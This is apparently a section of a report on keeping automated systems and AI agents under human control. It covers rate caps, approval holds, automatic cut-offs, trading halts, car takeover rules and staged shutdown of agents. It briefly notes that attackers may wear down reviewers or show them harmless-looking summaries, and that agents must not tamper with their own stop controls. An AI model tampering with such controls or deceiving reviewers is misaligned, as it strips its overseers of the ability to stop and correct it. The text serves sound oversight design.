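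Reviewing a decision afterwards can also help when the harm is slow and affects one person at a time. From January 2027, Colorado will let people request a human review of an adverse decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". If software wrongly rejects a job applicant, a review within a few days might still get them the job, but a review may achieve nothing once the employer has hired someone else.

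Lawmakers can also try to rule out nominal control. The EU's data protection law restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. Under official guidance, a token check doesn't count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. This answers part of Green's objection, but these laws don't generally require tests of whether reviewers catch wrong decisions. Such a test requires planted errors, whereas a regulator can check a reviewer's authority by reading a job description.

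Whether mandated oversight helps depends partly on what would happen without it. A rule that lets an agency use a dangerous system once it hires a reviewer does harm if the agency would otherwise have abandoned the system because nobody can supervise it. But if the agency would have used the system anyway, even a reviewer who catches one error in five prevents some damage. A law could reduce the danger by requiring agencies to test reviewers before a system goes into service, and by forbidding its use if they catch too few errors.

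It should also make the right person answerable. If a clerk has nine seconds to approve each payment, she can't reasonably answer for the forgeries she misses, but the manager who set that pace can, because he could slow the payments or hire a second clerk.

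## What to do when no human can act in time

Some operations move too fast for people to act in time, however many are assigned. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, give the example of balancing the load on an electricity grid, where equipment has to react within milliseconds to keep one failure from causing others. In slower operations, people could often act in time if the company changed how the operation works, for example by giving an overworked clerk more time for each payment.

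A company has six main options, listed here in order of preference with examples from the payment company:

| Measure | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Make the effect reversible | Keep deleted records for a week | Storage, and more data for thieves to steal |
| Hold the action until someone approves it | An engineer confirms each routing change | Delay and reviewers' wages |
| Cap its size, rate or reach | The agent can send at most $3,500 a minute | Genuine payments wait at busy times |
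| Add an automatic cut-off | Software suspends the agent if it deletes over 100 records a minute | False alarms and missed faults |
| Design a safe state | A simpler program takes over urgent payments | A backup that the company has to build and test |
| Forbid the operation | The agent loses its permission to delete | The work goes undone, or people have to do it |

The order of these measures is a convention, like the ladder. Reversals, holds and caps can give people enough time to act while preserving most of the agent's usefulness. A cut-off or a safe state works without human help, so its success depends on how well engineers anticipated the fault. Banning the operation means losing its benefits.

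The military standard ranks removing a hazard first, and a company should likewise start by removing permissions its agent doesn't need. If the payments agent never has to delete records, it can do its job without that permission. Banning an operation is the last resort only when the operation is worth keeping.

The best starting point depends on what limits people's control. If they respond reliably but late, a cap may be enough. If a partner bank has to consent to a reversal, the company can negotiate that consent in advance. If stopping the agent would do serious harm, the company needs to establish a safe state before working on a faster stop.

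### Reversals and holds

If the payment company hides deleted records for a week before erasing them, an engineer has a week instead of a minute to notice a mistake. But customers' data stays exposed to theft for a week longer, and customers who asked the company to erase their data may object.

Some functions that seem to reverse an action only delay it. Gmail's "undo send" works by waiting up to 30 seconds before sending an e-mail, which then goes out unless the user cancels it. When a mistake could be serious, the action should instead wait for approval, so that it doesn't go ahead unreviewed when no one is available.

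If the agent makes 1,000 payments a day and each takes two minutes to check, approving them all takes 33 hours of work a day, enough to occupy more than four full-time reviewers. Checking only the 20 largest takes 40 minutes. It also gives reviewers less reason to approve by reflex, a habit attackers may exploit. Google DeepMind researchers expect some attacks on agents to deliberately wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

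Critics object that holds remove the speed that made the agent worth using. This is true of share trading, where a price may last less than a second, but much less true of a supplier's invoice that isn't due for 30 days. A hold only needs to last long enough for people to respond. At the payment company, 28 minutes would be enough for Level 1, so holding payments overnight would add delay for little benefit.

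### How a cap limits the loss

If people will stop a fault eventually, a cap limits how much it can cost before they do:

maximum loss = permitted rate × time needed

Suppose the payment network starts settling payments immediately, so the company can no longer cancel them. The first two times in the table covered 95% and 99% of the engineers' responses in the drills. The last column shows what happens if nobody hears the alarm for most of an hour:

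| Permitted rate | Loss after 14 minutes | Loss after 19 minutes | Loss after 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a minute | $14,000 | $19,000 | $60,000 |
| $3,500 a minute | $49,000 | $66,500 | $210,000 |
| $10,000 a minute | $140,000 | $190,000 | $600,000 |

A cap can also raise the level of control. If the company counts only losses of $100,000 or more as serious, a cap of $3,500 a minute gives the engineers over 28 minutes before a serious loss. 95% of their responses take effect within half that time, so the operation moves from Level 4 to Level 1, even though nobody can recall an individual payment.

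The period over which the software counts payments matters as much as the rate. A limit of $60,000 an hour averages $1,000 a minute, but a faulty agent could send $60,000 at 9:59 and another $60,000 at 10:00. The company could lose $120,000 before anyone reacts, compared with about $20,000 under a limit of $1,000 a minute. A daily limit with the same average rate would allow an even larger loss.

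If nobody responds, only a fixed limit on total spending protects the company. An engineer should check the payments already made before renewing the limit.

Caps help most when harm would otherwise accelerate. The earlier e-mail outbreak infected 63 accounts in an hour and would reach 4,095 in two. If the mail server limits the assistants to five new infections every ten minutes, the totals are 22 after one hour and 52 after two. The cap has to apply to the whole company, because if each account had its own, the total allowed would grow with the outbreak.

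### Limits and halts in stock trading

Financial markets have used such controls for years because trading software can lose money faster than people can read a warning. In 2010, the SEC adopted its market access rule, which requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. These checks must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones.

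These pre-trade limits work only if software enforces them. Knight Capital had set a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted positions built up, but the SEC found that the account wasn't linked to automatic controls on the firm's overall exposure.

Trading halts respond to prices instead of individual orders. For most of the day, large US companies' shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Under a separate rule, all share trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. Trading stops again if the fall reaches 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020.

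Even a pause too short for anyone to investigate the cause of a problem can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in a major stock index future for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. The investigation by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that selling pressure eased during the pause and the price soon began to recover.

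### The automated off switch

In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the engineer John McDermid uses trading halts as an example of an "automated off switch". Engineers define a boundary for acceptable behaviour, and a mechanism shuts the system down when the system is about to cross it. They have to show that the mechanism detects the problem reliably and soon enough, and that shutting down is safe and secure. This is harder when the system uses machine learning and changes during operation.

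Choosing the boundary is difficult even for a simple agent. Suppose the payments agent normally deletes 20 records a minute and the cut-off stops it above 100. A fault that deletes 90 a minute would never trigger the cut-off and would destroy 5,400 records an hour. A lower threshold would stop this fault but might also stop the agent on a busy day. The company could add a second threshold of 2,000 deletions an hour, which would stop the slower fault after about 22 minutes. Neither threshold would stop an agent that deletes only a few records, but the wrong ones.

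An automated off switch is suitable only if the system can simply stop. A system that can't must keep working until it reaches a "minimum risk state", McDermid says. A car may need only tens of seconds to pull over, while a ship may need several days to reach port. He considers this the hardest case to prove safe, because engineers must show that the system can keep operating safely after part of it has failed, even if the failed part is the AI.

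McDermid argues that human control is always possible, because people can decide beforehand whether to use the system. The ladder defines control more narrowly, so a system that depends entirely on its automatic stop is still at Level 4.

### A car that can stop without its driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives a detailed example of how a safe state can work. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed without continuous supervision. It applies to their use on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, where a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows speeds up to 130 kilometres an hour.

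When the system needs the driver to take over, it follows this sequence:

| Time after the first warning | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a warning, adds a sound or vibration, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and adds vibration if there was none |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts to stop and switches on its hazard lights |
| About 19 seconds at the earliest, from 130 km/h | Comes to a standstill |

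If a car driving itself knows in advance that it can't continue past a certain point, such as a motorway exit, it must warn the driver early enough that it can still stop before that point without help. The regulation aims for braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 360 metres during the ten-second warning and another 160 while braking, so it must start the warning more than half a kilometre before the point. After a severe failure, it may start to stop immediately.

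The driver can take over at any time during this sequence. Ten seconds is enough for many people, but in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, some drivers needed up to 26 seconds. Under this rule, a slow driver ends up in a stationary car instead of a crash, so the carmaker doesn't have to prove that every driver will respond.

The car monitors whether its driver is available. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or deliberate movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver and must start the takeover sequence within 15 seconds. If the driver falls asleep just after the last sign, the car may have to drive safely with nobody ready to help for about a minute before it stops, covering more than two kilometres at full speed.

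Sudden dangers leave even less room for a driver. If another car cuts in at a steady, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > v / 12 + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. At a difference of 10 metres per second, the car has to cope with anything over about 1.2 seconds. The average driver takes 2.7 seconds just to take control, so the regulation makes the car brake or swerve by itself.

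A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, so a system that drives faster than 60 kilometres an hour must be able to change lanes while stopping. The regulation requires the car to stop in the safest place it can reach in the circumstances, which may still be its current lane.

The manoeuvre can also injure someone. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, and staying there would have been safer, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

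Cars without a driver have nobody to warn, so the automatic stop matters even more. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN forum adopted rules for fully autonomous vehicles in June 2026 and expects them to take effect in January 2027. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal the engineering association made while the rules were still in draft, points out that manufacturers wouldn't have to report that a car had stopped in an unsafe place or come into conflict with other traffic while stopping. Without such reports, regulators may not learn how safe these automatic stops are.

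### Stopping an agent in stages

An AI agent seldom has a safe place to stop, as a car has the roadside, but it can often continue in a reduced form. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers this under "interruptibility". People should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with those controls. The Consensus recommends that developers build the controls outside the agent's own reasoning and offer several levels of intervention, from throttling and pausing to isolation and termination.

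At the payment company, throttling could mean cutting the agent's limit from $3,500 a minute to $350. If the problem continues, the company could pause the agent, then withdraw its bank credentials, and finally shut it down. Under the Consensus, each company that uses an agent sets its own thresholds, in proportion to how serious the problem is.

A cheaper first response makes it reasonable to act on doubtful alarms. In the earlier example, stopping at every alarm cost $500,000 for each real failure, because 49 of every 50 alarms were false. If throttling the agent while someone checks costs $200, throttling at every alarm costs $10,000 for each real failure, plus the cost of one full stop.

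Working through the steps in order can delay a shutdown, though. If staff take five minutes to judge whether each of three milder steps has worked, they won't shut the agent down for 15 minutes. It is better to have software throttle the agent immediately and let staff decide what to do next, including terminating it without trying the other steps first.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. The Consensus makes whoever controls the environment an agent runs in responsible for halting the agent and reversing its effects. This could be the company using the agent, the platform hosting it, or both. If both are responsible, each may expect the other to do the work, so their contract should specify who restores what and how quickly.

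Google Cloud has suggested grouping an agent's actions into bundles that people can reverse as a unit. This would help if a faulty agent had changed a thousand records, but 990 of those changes might have been correct, and customers may have relied on them since. A company can also reverse changes only in systems it controls, such as its own database, so it can't undo an e-mail that a stranger has already read.

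The Consensus draws mainly on published guidance and developers' accounts of their own practices. It shows that many organisations recommend similar controls, which is weaker evidence than a test of how well those controls work.

### When a cut-off causes harm

People may behave differently because they know a cut-off exists. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on 4 January and again on 7 January, the second time within half an hour of opening. Critics argued that investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, which made the stop more likely. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. The thresholds were probably too close together, since the first two US thresholds are three times as far apart.

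Cut-offs that protect individual machines can also damage the system those machines belong to. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that power plants disconnected as the voltage rose, and that losing them pushed the voltage higher, which caused more plants to disconnect. Disconnecting may have been sensible for a single plant, but together the disconnections left millions of people without electricity.

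For an essential service, a company should test what an automatic cut-off does to everything that depends on the system. A hospital's ordering agent, for example, might hand over to a fixed list of standard orders instead of stopping. The cut-off also needs a source of information separate from the system's, and preferably more than one, because a single faulty sensor was enough to make Boeing's MCAS activate wrongly.

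A system that has to stop automatically can still wait for a human before restarting, because there is usually time to think by then. Sharma and Pursiainen suggest full automation for stabilising a grid within milliseconds but human approval before restoring service, when a mistake could cause major harm. The lane-keeping regulation similarly forbids a car to drive off after an automatic emergency stop until someone takes manual action.

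Sharma and Pursiainen also warn against expecting too much of either AI or people in a crisis. AI may fail when events go beyond what its designers modelled, and stress and too much information impair people's judgement. Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often either happens.

### When people make decisions worse

Adding a person can lower the quality of decisions that a system already makes well. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to be less accurate than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, and more accurate than the person alone when the person was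 better.

The AI systems in those experiments are now old, but later studies found similar problems. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%. These people were seeking advice, not supervising an agent, so the result applies to oversight only indirectly, but it does show that improving a model doesn't automatically improve how well people perform with it.

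In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to pass uncertain cases to people.

This policy is weak when the AI is confidently wrong, because no human sees the case. People may also be unprepared for the few cases that reach them. RAPS gives the example of a partly automated car that might travel 100,000 kilometres before an accident, by which time its driver may trust it too much to take over.

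Average accuracy is also a poor measure when some mistakes cost far more than others. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 payments a month and one, a $30,000 forgery, is wrong. A reviewer catches half of these forgeries but also wrongly blocks 20 good payments a month, at a cost of $50 each. She lowers the share of correct decisions from 99.9% to about 98%, but saves the company an average of $15,000 a month at a cost of $1,000, plus her wages. If each wrongly blocked payment instead cost $1,000, perhaps because a supplier stopped deliveries, her mistakes would cost $20,000 a month, more than the $15,000 she saves. The company would then do better to let the agent pay without review and cap the possible losses.
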